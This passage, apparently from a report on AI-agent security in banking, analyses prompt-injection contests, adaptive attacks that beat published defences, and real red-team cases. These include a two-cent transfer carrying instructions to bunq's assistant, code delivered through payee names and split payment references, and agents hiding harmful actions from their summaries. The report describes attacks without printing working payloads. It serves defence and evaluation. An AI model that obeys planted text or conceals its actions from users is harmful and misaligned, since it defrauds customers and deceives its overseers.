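Gray Swan has since turned the contest into a series devoted to indirect injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists a round in the last quarter of 2025 and five more by August 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed the first round in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In that round, 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times.

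This time an attack usually had to both get the agent to take a harmful action and keep any trace of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, and the user misses the deadline. A clerk who approves payments based on an agent's own summary faces the same risk.

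Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate the risk for payments because they exclude attacks where the agent took the harmful action but then revealed it, and revealing it doesn't help much if the money has already left. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The most resistant models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts.

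In other ways the contest favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they had to produce. A thief who emails an invoice to a bank normally has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. I would be wary of calling the rates an upper bound, because they average over everyone who took part, and skill was very uneven. One person produced the most widely effective group of attacks, 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

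Attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. After about 12,000 attempts, Opus 4.5 had still resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at least once in all 37. A bank's agents will probably be similarly uneven, with a few tasks accounting for most of the risk.

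Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. In the opposite direction almost nothing carried over, and no attack taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but the pattern matches the earlier contest. It has two practical consequences:

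- A second model from another supplier is a weak check on a strong first one, because an attack good enough to beat the first has a fair chance of beating both.
- A bank that develops its test attacks on a cheap model and then runs them on an expensive one will get a reassuring result that means little.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

A guardrail may not protect a bank that can't rely on the model itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Some are meant to stop injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The reported attack success rates for most of the 12 had been near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The table shows the results for several of the injection defences.

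| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
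| PIGuard | A separate filter flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and flags tool calls that appear both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the first two had let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The difference comes from how developers test. Many test against a published list of attacks that worked on an older model. They often build the defence with similar examples, so a good score mostly shows that it recognises familiar attacks. Other developers run an off-the-shelf program that searches for new attacks, but they give it little computing time and don't adapt it to the defence.

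Nasr and colleagues instead chose a method to suit each defence. One method was an automated search guided by a score for how close each text came to working. Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One read like a routine office policy, which a filter can't block without also blocking many genuine ones. A system that handles only familiar cases is still useful in most applications of machine learning, but attackers look for unfamiliar cases.

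These conditions were arguably too generous to the attacker, because the search program received each filter's confidence score after every try and had no limit on computing. A bank's filter would not send its score to a thief, though a thief could practise on a filter that is on general sale. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 human participants, with only limited feedback, collectively broke every defence they faced. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69% and the humans, taken together, in all of them.

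The attacks also got past combinations of filters. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which seems right because most people who send a bank a doctored invoice will not have spent a week optimising it.

All 12 defences depend on a model to detect or resist hostile text. The study is therefore not evidence against designs such as CaMeL and the payee rule, which do not depend on this.

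### Rates for the models of 2026

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the type of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat reported all three for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took the later figures in the table from Anthropic's June system card.

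| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | Not specified | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Not specified | 0.41% |

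Attacks on the same model succeeded 0% of the time when it edited code and 78.6% of the time when it operated a screen. A bank whose agent must click through an old system's screens, because the system has no other interface, therefore takes on much more risk than one whose agent edits code. The safeguards helped, but more than half of the attacks on the screen-operating agent still succeeded within 200 attempts.

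These figures also show that repeated attempts are far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts. Reaching that rate took 200, so attacks must have failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

The 0.41% figure for Fable 5 also needs careful interpretation. It could be the share of single attempts that worked, in which case an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a better-than-even chance of at least one success. If it is instead the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 tries, the model is very resistant.

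None of these rates come from tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, the newest models on sale in December 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in agents among the contents of the Fable 5.2 system card, and a bank buying that model should start with that section. The closest result for OpenAI's models is for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content, the same pattern as in the Gray Swan contest.

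Resistance has clearly improved since early 2025, but the tests have also changed, so Fable 5's 0.41% is not directly comparable with the 27.1% from the first contest. Opus 4.8 has a worse coding score in the table than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because it faced a harder test. Comparisons within one test are safer, and in one of these Fable 5 let through about a fifth as many coding attacks as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

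In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, every model failed in every setting. In its second contest, by the end of the year, the best model, Opus 4.5, held out in most settings. Some of the improvement is due to fewer attacks, since the first contest averaged about 80,000 attempts per model and Opus 4.5 faced 12,000.

### Tests written for finance

General contests include some financial tasks, but people who know banking think of different harms. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, covers payments, lending, insurance, securities, risk management and compliance, including checks against money laundering. It tests ten models against eight attack techniques, from planted instructions to emotional pressure.

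Its most useful contribution may be the "vulnerability rate", the share of weaknesses that at least one of the eight techniques can exploit. If each technique worked on a different eighth of the weaknesses, the average attack success rate would be only 12.5%, but the vulnerability rate would be 100%. A thief can try all eight techniques, so the vulnerability rate is closer to what a bank needs to know.

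Other financial tests cover customers who ask a model to help with a crime. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) introduces FinRisk-Bench, a set of harmful requests about tax evasion, money laundering, insider trading, market manipulation, fraud and evading regulation. Its developers took 240 requests from five general collections, used GPT-4o to turn ordinary questions from financial firms' help pages into 42 requests with criminal intent, and added other machine-written requests. Three experts in financial regulation removed the unrealistic ones.

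A general test would lack the rewritten help-page questions. A request for help laundering money is easy to refuse when it uses the word "launder", but harder when it resembles a question about transfer limits. This matters much more for a bank's customer chatbot than for the invoice agent, whose user is an honest clerk.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) proposes adjusting scores for risk, which fits how banks already treat losses. A plain success rate would count a vague remark about tax and a workable laundering scheme as equal failures. Developers are also trying to make the models behave more safely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when it is working as an agent and someone asks it to help commit fraud.

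Finance-specific tests aren't always demanding. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which presents a family of language models for finance, describes red teaming with a prepared list of malicious prompts in nine categories. Each prompt comes with a description of the safe response, and another model judges whether the reply matches. The prompts went straight to the model without outside material, which makes the test easy to repeat but leaves out indirect injection. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, passing such a test is best read as evidence that old faults haven't returned.

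Milliman's exercise targeted the fictional Cornwall travel assistant, but several of the nine findings have obvious counterparts in a bank. After a polite follow-up question, the assistant revealed the database query and internal calls it had used. It gave out booking details of a supposed third party without checking who was asking. It also agreed to change the structure of its database after a user gradually worked the request into a normal conversation about bookings.

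The assistant's main guardrail checked whether a request was about travel in Cornwall. The assistant refused a question about the weather elsewhere, then answered once the user connected it to a permitted trip. A topic check would protect a bank even less, because a thief's request for a payment would be on topic for an agent meant to discuss payments.

DeepKeep's filter screened only the user's messages, so it would have missed the hotel owner's false notice, which came from the database. Milliman therefore recommends adding checks around tool calls and on the agent's output.

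The financial tests are more useful for choosing which attacks a bank should try than for estimating how often those attacks would succeed. Most of the models in FinVault are small or old by now, and Milliman gives findings without a success rate for each.

### Before and after repeated testing

It is easy to show that testing finds flaws, but banks pay to repeat it because they expect attacks to succeed less often afterwards. The best evidence that they do comes from Google DeepMind, which keeps attacking Gemini with adaptive methods in a programme described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The company uses an automated attacker to write injections that work, then trains Gemini on those cases to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company reports that attacks then succeeded less often,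 without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

SecurityWeek reports that one of these automated attacks, tested in an email scenario, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The two models differed in many ways besides the training, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

The result is more believable because Google used strong attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how exposed a system is, and that each injection has to work across many conversations the attacker hasn't seen. According to SecurityBrief UK, simpler defences in the same programme looked effective until they were tested against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues found something similar.

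Gemini 2.5, which Google's team had called its most secure model family to date, came last of the 13 models in the Gray Swan round at the end of 2025. Google's claim was about tool use, and the model did worst at operating a computer screen, but it would have come last even without the screen tasks. Months of automated attacks had made the model more resistant to attack than its predecessor, but a few hundred people still found many weaknesses.

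When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks were included because they had succeeded against it. But at most 369 of the 2,679 were included for that reason, and without them its rate would still be at least 36%. The success rate of these attacks therefore probably did fall by at least half between the two models, whatever the cause. New attacks written for Gemini 3 Pro would have succeeded more often than the replayed ones.

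Fixes for specific flaws have worked well against the attacks that prompted them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter on Fable 5 stops one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter would stop a jailbreak designed to get past it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair found that an email or calendar invitation could hijack Gemini assistants and, for example, switch on appliances in the user's home. After Google added protections, the researchers lowered their assessment of the risk to between very low and medium. This is some evidence that the protections helped, but it rests on the researchers' judgement rather than a measured rate.

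Most of the other studies identify weaknesses but do not report retesting a model after repairs. The organisers of the late-2025 contest gave developers the attacks on their own models, which should help with repairs, but did not test the repaired models. Milliman found nine weaknesses and tried out a filter, but did not report a second round of attacks on a rebuilt assistant. The financial benchmarks compare models at a single point in time.

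A bank that rents its model also can't use the method with the best results, which is to train the model on successful attacks, as Google did with Gemini. It has to send the attacks to the supplier and wait for a new version. Since Nasr and colleagues found instructions and filters easy to beat, the bank's own testing is likely to help mainly when it leads to changes in the agent's tools, permissions and payment rules.

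## Reports from banks that have deployed agents

Very few banks have published accounts of attacks on their AI agents. The most detailed account comes from Blue41, a security firm that found a flaw in the agent used by bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. The other accounts come from customers of a bank, security staff speaking at conferences, and a bank writing to regulators. All of these sources have some interest in how the events are presented.

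### A two-cent transfer at bunq

bunq's app has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. When a customer asks for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records and passes them to a language model, which writes the summary. Each record includes a description, which is whatever the sender of the money chose to type.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a target customer €0.02 with instructions for the model in the description field. They didn't need to do anything else. When the customer later asked the assistant a routine question, it fetched the attacker's transfer along with the rest, and the model followed the instructions. Its answer included what looked like a request from the bank to confirm the customer's login. This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and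 Van hamme don't mention any real victims.

This message appeared in the bank's own app and could include real transactions, so customers would probably have believed it. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince the reader that it comes from the bank. Five weeks earlier, the bank had announced its own survey results under the title *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*.

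The attack is also cheap, since sending two cents to each of 100,000 customers would cost €2,000. But the thief would need a stolen or borrowed account to send the money from, and a bank might well notice one account paying thousands of strangers.

bunq already had guardrails. In Blue41's tests, a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence. The successful text had no telltale phrase, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and looked much like ordinary transaction data. A filter that reads a description by itself has little to object to in such a text, because the harm arises only when the model combines it with the customer's question and account data. Nasr and colleagues beat other filters with similarly bland texts.

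Vissers and Van hamme discussed four repairs with the bank:

- passing fewer untrusted transaction fields to the model
- separating data from instructions more clearly
- restricting the links that the assistant can put in its answers
- monitoring the assistant for unusual answers

They write that they and bunq then "validated together" that the repairs had resolved the vulnerability. They don't say which of the four repairs bunq adopted, how many attacks they tried afterwards, or whether they tried new wordings. These details matter because the repairs differ in strength. Keeping descriptions from reaching the model prevents them from hijacking it, whatever their wording. If bunq only separated data from instructions more clearly, an attack would be less likely to work but still possible, so a few failed attempts would prove little.

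Blue41 sells the fourth repair, behavioural monitoring. In another version of the case study, which omits the bank's name, Blue41 describes its product, which learns how an assistant normally behaves and flags departures, and invites readers to book an introduction. The flaw is hard to doubt, since Blue41 named the bank, which could have contradicted it. But the conclusion that guardrails need behavioural monitoring behind them also promotes Blue41's product, and the case study contains no evidence that monitoring would have caught this attack.

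### Code in a bank's chat window

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar flaw at an unnamed business bank. The security firm has a company account at the bank, so its testers came across the chatbot as customers. The firm gains publicity from the story, but the bank hadn't hired it.

This chatbot could take actions as well as answer questions. A tester asked it to add a payee whose name contained a piece of web-page code. The chat window treated the chatbot's answer as part of the web page, so the tester's browser ran the code instead of displaying it. The tester got this attack, called cross-site scripting, to work within two minutes. Web developers have known how to prevent it for more than twenty years.

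A longer version of the code loaded a program from an outside server, made requests to the bank's systems as the logged-in customer, and sent the customer's email address out of the bank. Positive Security says only the bank's extra login check for sensitive actions would have stopped such a program from emptying the account.

So far, the attack worked only if a customer pasted hostile code into the chat. The testers then looked for ways a stranger could deliver the code, and found two. The first was an invoice with white text, like the one that fooled Marta's agent. A customer who uploaded it and asked the chatbot to add the supplier as a payee would trigger the code.

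The second was the payment reference. In European transfers, it is limited to 140 characters and can't include some of the symbols that web code needs. These limits happen to make this kind of attack very unlikely on an ordinary banking website, but they gave much less protection once a language model read the references. The testers split a disguised version of the code across two one-cent transfers and relied on the chatbot to reassemble it.

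The evidence for the transfer route is weaker than for the invoice. The testers were wary of sending too many hostile payments through live banking systems, so in their demonstration they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question, which a real victim wouldn't do.

The bank also had filters, which blocked the best-known form of the code and some bluntly worded instructions, but the testers got past them with less common code and a politer request.

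Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank acknowledged it two days later, after a reminder, and announced a fix within three hours. The bank had initially classified the flaw as one that customers could use only against themselves, which would have been true without the invoice and the transfers. A quick retest suggested that the chat window now always displayed the chatbot's answers as plain text.

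This repair is easier to trust than bunq's because ordinary software applies it to every answer, whatever the model writes. But it blocks only the code, so if the chatbot still reads payment references, a stranger could try Blue41's trick to make it deliver a false message in plain words. Positive Security doesn't report testing that.

### Controls that would have limited the harm

Both assistants had permission to read the customer's transactions and to answer the customer, so most zero-trust checks on an agent would have let these attacks through. The table applies the main controls to the two cases.

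| Control | False login request at bunq | Code in the business bank's chat |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity and short-lived tokens for the assistant | No effect | No effect |
| A check on each tool call | No effect, because the assistant may read these records | No effect on reading the records |
| Payee and amount limits on the assistant | No effect, because the assistant pays nobody | No effect, because the code acts as the customer |
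| Passing on only the fields that a question needs | Stops the attack unless the question needs the descriptions | The same for transfers, but no help against the invoice |
| A rule on what answers may contain | Removes a link, but not a false phone number | Stops the code if answers appear as plain text |
| A fresh check, tied to the customer's device, before any payment | Limits what a thief can do with a stolen password | Could stop payments, but the code can still read the account |

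Passing fewer fields to the agent applies least privilege to the contents of a record. This works well when a customer asks how much they spent last month, because the agent needs only dates and amounts. It fails when a customer asks what a payment was for, because the answer is in the description. The bank then has to give the agent that untrusted text and control the agent's output.

The device check protects the customer's account, not the assistant. A one-time code sent by text message would add little protection, because a customer who believes the false request may type in the code too. A key stored on the customer's phone works better, since the customer can't read it out or type it into a thief's website.

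Each demonstration involved only one customer's account. If a bank gave its assistant access to every customer's records, an attacker could use a payment description to request other customers' data. Limiting the assistant to the current customer's records is therefore worthwhile, even though it would have stopped neither attack.

### Lloyds Banking Group

Lloyds, which has around 23 million customers, attacks its own agents before outsiders do. Manija Poulatova and Kirsty Montignani, from its security staff, described the programme at a conference on 4 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* gives the fullest account of the session.

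Lloyds puts all its agents in an internal marketplace, so the security team can see them in one place. The marketplace serves as the register in a zero-trust design. A register helps only with agents listed in it, and neither speaker is reported as saying how Lloyds finds agents that employees build elsewhere.

Each use of agents has its own team, in which security, compliance and responsible-AI staff work together. No agent goes live until every accountable owner is satisfied with how the team has managed the risks. Each owner therefore has a veto, which should make it harder for a business unit to push an agent through over a security objection. To use that veto well, the owners need test results good enough to judge the risks.

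Identity is less settled, and Poulatova called it "the biggest question right now" for agents. Lloyds uses its cloud suppliers' identity tools and wants to move to one system for all of them once the industry agrees on standards. It wants staff to be able to use agents' identities to recognise unusual behaviour and shut down or restrict the agent responsible.

Lloyds also requires signed tools. Montignani said an agent can call only the tool it is supposed to call and can't create new tools or skills. This reduces the damage an agent can do and leaves records for regulators. It wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use, which is how the invoice agent would have paid the thief.

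The bank started with uses in investments, pensions and customer support that Montignani described as low-risk and high-value. An agent that explains a pension statement might be low-risk, but one that moves a pension pot would not be, and the account of the session doesn't include details of what the bank's agents can do with pensions.

Lloyds uses the OWASP list for its red teaming. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list and spoke in the same session, called this the first use of it in a production red-teaming environment. The session took place at OWASP's own event, so he had an interest in presenting it as a success. In a January talk on the security of AI agents, Sotiropoulos cited a data leak through Microsoft's Copilot as an example and said that zero trust still matters but is not enough alone. His other remedies for the leak included separation of duties and monitoring of use.

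Poulatova said that human testers can't keep up with hundreds of agent projects, so the bank is experimenting with automated attack tools. Montignani then said, "We did see evidence of agent hijack."

That is the most informative sentence in the account, but it lacks almost every detail needed to interpret it. The context suggests that the hijacking happened in tests. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor the summary by the organiser, Infosecurity Europe, gives a rate, the number of agents tested, what the hijacked agents did, or whether another control stopped them. One success in ten attempts would be a reason to withdraw an agent, whereas one in 100,000, with a gateway blocking the resulting action, might be a reason to leave it running.

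The admission still deserves some weight, because a bank gains little by telling an audience that attackers could take over its agents. Lloyds credits generative AI with about £50 million of value in 2025 and expects more than £100 million in 2026, so it has an interest in making the technology look safe.

Montignani's remark was also an argument for monitoring agents while they run. The number of log entries makes that difficult. Lloyds's customers generate about seven billion a year, or 19 million a day. If a monitor wrongly flagged one entry in 100,000, staff would have about 190 false alarms to check every day.

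### JPMorganChase

JPMorganChase has published more of its thinking on agent security than any other large bank, but no test results. Its March 2026 article sets out the "lethal trifecta" test described earlier: untrusted input, sensitive data and authority to act externally.

The bunq case suggests that a bank using that test should count a message to a customer as an external action. An assistant that only answers questions reads untrusted payment descriptions and holds sensitive data, but it seems unable to act externally because it talks only to the bank's own customer. A bank could therefore give it lighter controls, even though the bunq assistant's answer was enough to do harm, since a deceived customer would have carried out the next step.

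JPMorganChase also wants data to be labeled with how sensitive it is and what it may be used for, and wants software to enforce those labels wherever the data goes. It would hold suppliers to the same rules. These labels are similar to the ones in Microsoft's FIDES, which stopped every attack in the simulated bank but left nearly half the legitimate tasks unfinished. JPMorganChase doesn't say whether it has built such labels or how much work they would block.

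A longer statement followed in July. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had published draft advice about AI in June and invited comments. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation* lists eight practices for governing agents, with zero trust as the fourth and continuous assurance as part of the sixth. Several go beyond the March article:

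- **Zero trust.** The list of things that get no automatic trust includes the user, the documents an agent retrieves, the results its tools return and any other agents it works with.
- **Testing.** For riskier agents, testers try to get the agent to act outside its purpose. They examine the steps along the way as well as the result, because an agent that gives the right answer may have searched far more customer records than it needed.
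- **Failure.** An agent that can't finish a task safely should pause, hand over to a person or return to a known safe state, and should avoid repeating a failing step over and over.
- **Approval.** The bank reviews how often people approve, change or override what agents propose. If Marta approved every payment for six months, this review would reveal it.

The last of these is cheap and would help with approver fatigue. A bank could go further and slip a few deliberately wrong payments into the queue to see whether anyone rejects them.

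The letter consists mostly of recommendations, usually phrased as "firms should consider". JPMorganChase says it is building this framework now to support more advanced agents later, and that many of the practices remain "nascent". The letter is therefore weak evidence of which practices the largest US bank already uses, though it is good evidence of which ones the bank considers sensible.

JPMorganChase's letter to the FSB is also lobbying. It asks the FSB to avoid fixed technical requirements for banks, and it asks for minimum controls and more openness from the companies that supply AI to them. Both requests can be defended, since controls for agents are changing quickly and a bank that rents its model can't inspect it. But both would also suit JPMorganChase if it had put none of the eight practices in place.

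Other banks disclosed much less. The FSB (2026) lists about 120 respondents, and only around a dozen are banks writing in their own name. Most of the others are trade associations, technology companies, consultancies and individuals. UBS, the Swiss bank, referred the FSB to the trade associations' responses for details on agentic systems.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the document that all of them were commenting on, includes case studies from unnamed institutions. None of the case studies in its parts on testing, human oversight and cyber risk describes an attack on an agent. In one, a large international bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it didn't consistently beat the existing model, and kept the old one. Banks seldom publish disappointing results about their AI, and this bank did so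 anonymously about a system that wasn't an agent.

### An assistant for security analysts

The fullest practitioners' account of continuous testing comes from outside banking. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) reports a conference talk by Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance, which makes car loans, and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, a meat producer. They had built AI assistants for security operations centres, where analysts watch for and respond to attacks.

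When an alert comes in, an analyst typically has to search five to seven tools for evidence. The assistant collects the evidence, drafts a summary and suggests what to look up next. Much of what it reads may come from attackers, because an intruder can leave text in a log or a support ticket. Gupta and Mittal therefore treat all of this material as untrusted.

The assistant has read-only access by default, and an analyst must approve any response to an attack. It must also link every claim to evidence, so the analyst can check more than the assistant's summary. Gupta and Mittal continuously ran automated scoring and simulated attacks, looking for data theft and unsafe use of tools, and tracked versions as they would for other production software. This is close to continuous adversarial evaluation as a bank would practise it, but they published no attack success rates.

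They reported that the average time to detect a threat fell by 36%, the average time to respond by 22%, and the false-positive rate by 16 percentage points. American Banker doesn't give the number of alerts or say what else changed, so the assistant may not have caused all of the improvement. Gupta attributed the gains to documentation and evidence-gathering. When the teams let the model make decisions or act on alerts, it created new incidents.

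The assistants saved time in this job even though they had no power to act, according to figures from the people who built them. This is useful to banks because removing that power is the simplest zero-trust control, and the usual objection is that it makes an agent pointless.

### Missing numbers

A single confirmed case proves that a flaw can exist. Blue41 and Positive Security showed that text from a stranger can reach a bank's assistant through ordinary banking documents and records, and that the banks' filters didn't stop it. The cases also show that such flaws can be fixed quickly. If the speakers' account is accurate, Lloyds has shown that a large bank with old systems can register its agents and sign their tools.

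The published cases are too skewed a selection to estimate how common such flaws are, or how much any control reduces them. With two published cases, the number of vulnerable banks could be two or two hundred. Both of the flaws that outsiders found ended well, but a bank with a flaw it can't fix has good reason to keep quiet. A bank whose tests found nothing has little to present at a conference, and security firms choose which clients to write about.

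The accounts don't include the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether Blue41's injection worked the first time or after weeks of trying. The closest thing to a measure of difficulty is Positive Security's figure of two minutes, which was for code the tester typed in personally. The accounts also don't compare success rates before and after a repair, as Google did for Gemini, or with and without a control, as in the AgentDojo experiments.

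Suppliers give different automation figures for Finn, bunq's assistant. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* says Finn resolves about 80% of support requests automatically. CX Today points out that a case study by Amazon's cloud division gives several automation figures within the same article, one of them above 82%. The differences are small and may come from different definitions, but they show why a claim that a vulnerability is "effectively resolved" needs numbers behind it. Vissers and Van hamme don't say whether Finn was the assistant they attacked, or which model that assistant ran on, so readers can't compare the result with the model's published injection rates.

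Banks have a reason to keep working attacks secret, since thieves could use them. Milliman could describe its nine findings because its travel assistant was fictional. But a bank could publish counts without revealing the text of the attacks. The most useful counts would be the number of attempts, the number of distinct ideas behind them, how often the agent tried to do something harmful, how often the gateway blocked it, and the same figures after repairs. The Bank of England already pools findings from its CBEST tests without naming the banks, and it could do the same for tests of agents.

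## What breach records show about zero trust in practice

Breach records are poorly suited to the most direct test of zero trust, which would compare breaches at organisations that use it with breaches at organisations that don't. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but its summary sorts them by attacker, method, industry and region, not by the victim's security design. Readers can see from the data how attackers got in, but have to infer whether zero trust would have stopped them.

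### Why comparing organisations misleads

Researchers can survey firms on whether they have adopted zero trust and how many breaches they have had. Even a large difference in breaches between adopters and non-adopters may be weak evidence that zero trust works, because firms with more money tend to buy more of every security control.

Banks that adopt zero trust could have fewer breaches even if it had no effect, because it is expensive and banks with large security budgets are more likely to adopt it. Suppose 100 banks have large security budgets and a 4% chance of a breach each year, and another 100 have small budgets and a 10% chance. If 80 of the large-budget banks and 20 of the small-budget banks adopt zero trust, the adopters will average a 5.2% chance of a breach and the other banks 8.8%. A survey would find about 41% fewer breaches among adopters, and the whole difference would come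 from their budgets.

Other errors make zero trust look worse than it is. It calls for much more logging, so adopters may discover breaches that other banks never notice. Some firms adopt it because of a breach, as Google did after a 2009 intrusion. A survey covering the past five years would count such a firm as an adopter with a breach, even though the breach came first.

It is also hard to tell which organisations have adopted zero trust. Rose and colleagues expected most to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security. A bank that checks every employee's login but lets its old payment servers accept one another's connections without checks could truthfully report in a survey that it uses zero trust. If an attacker then gets in through those servers, the breach will count in the survey as a failure of zero trust, even though the servers didn't use it.

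Breach counts and costs come largely from the victims, who may not know how much they lost and have reasons to underreport it. Verizon warns that differences between industries partly reflect their reporting rules and the size of each sample. In the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) also call breach data incomplete.

Verizon has figures on how quickly organisations fix basic parts of zero trust. It followed 7,513 cases in which a supplier's cloud accounts lacked properly secured multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Half of the faults were fixed within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. Fixing half the cases of weak passwords and mistaken permissions took almost eight months, so a supplier can have a zero-trust policy while its permissions still need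 correcting.

A bank could get better evidence from its own network than from a survey. It could introduce the controls one department at a time, in random order, and have the same testers attack every department before and after each rollout. The departments still waiting for the controls would show how much the results changed for other reasons.

### Capital One

The 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, a large American card issuer, is unusually well documented because it led to a criminal trial and a regulator's order. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019) gives the FBI's account. The bank kept its data on rented cloud servers. A misconfigured firewall let an outsider reach one of the servers and obtain the credentials of an account named after the firewall. The account was a non-human identity with permission to list more than 700 folders of the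 bank's data and copy the contents of at least some of them.

Most of the stolen data came from credit card applications. Capital One estimated that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. According to Martini, the stolen data included only about 120,000 Social Security numbers, along with 77,000 bank account numbers. The bank had encrypted some of the most sensitive data or replaced it with placeholders, which seems to have limited the damage after every other control failed.

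A jury convicted Paige Thompson of seven federal crimes in 2022. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, she had built a tool to look for misconfigured cloud accounts and took data from more than 30 organisations, so Capital One was not the only one to have misconfigured its account.

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) traces the problem to about 2015, when the bank failed to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud. The OCC also found faults in the bank's network security controls, its protection against data loss and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors missed many of the weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account for some of the concerns the auditors did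 raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the penalty against Capital One as the OCC's first significant one against a bank over a data breach. Capital One also settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million. The penalty and settlement together come to about $2.70 for each American affected.

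The OCC's findings don't mention the firewall's permissions, but Dark Reading's *Capital One Breach Conviction Exposes Scale of Cloud Entitlement Risk* quotes a case study in which researchers at MIT's business school considered it "very likely" that the bank had insufficient controls on identity and access. The researchers concluded that regular reviews to check that permissions followed least privilege could have prevented the incident.

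That seems right, because a firewall inspects traffic, and it is hard to see why its account would need to read credit card applications. Checking the account's identity would have achieved little, since the credentials were genuine, but a zero-trust policy can also factor in how an account normally behaves. According to Martini, the firewall's account did not ordinarily list the bank's folders, and the requests came through services that hide a user's location. Such a policy could have counted either fact against the requests.

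Capital One's logs recorded the copying on 22 March, but the bank didn't learn of it until 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data appeared to have leaked. The logs didn't help until the bank had a reason to check them.

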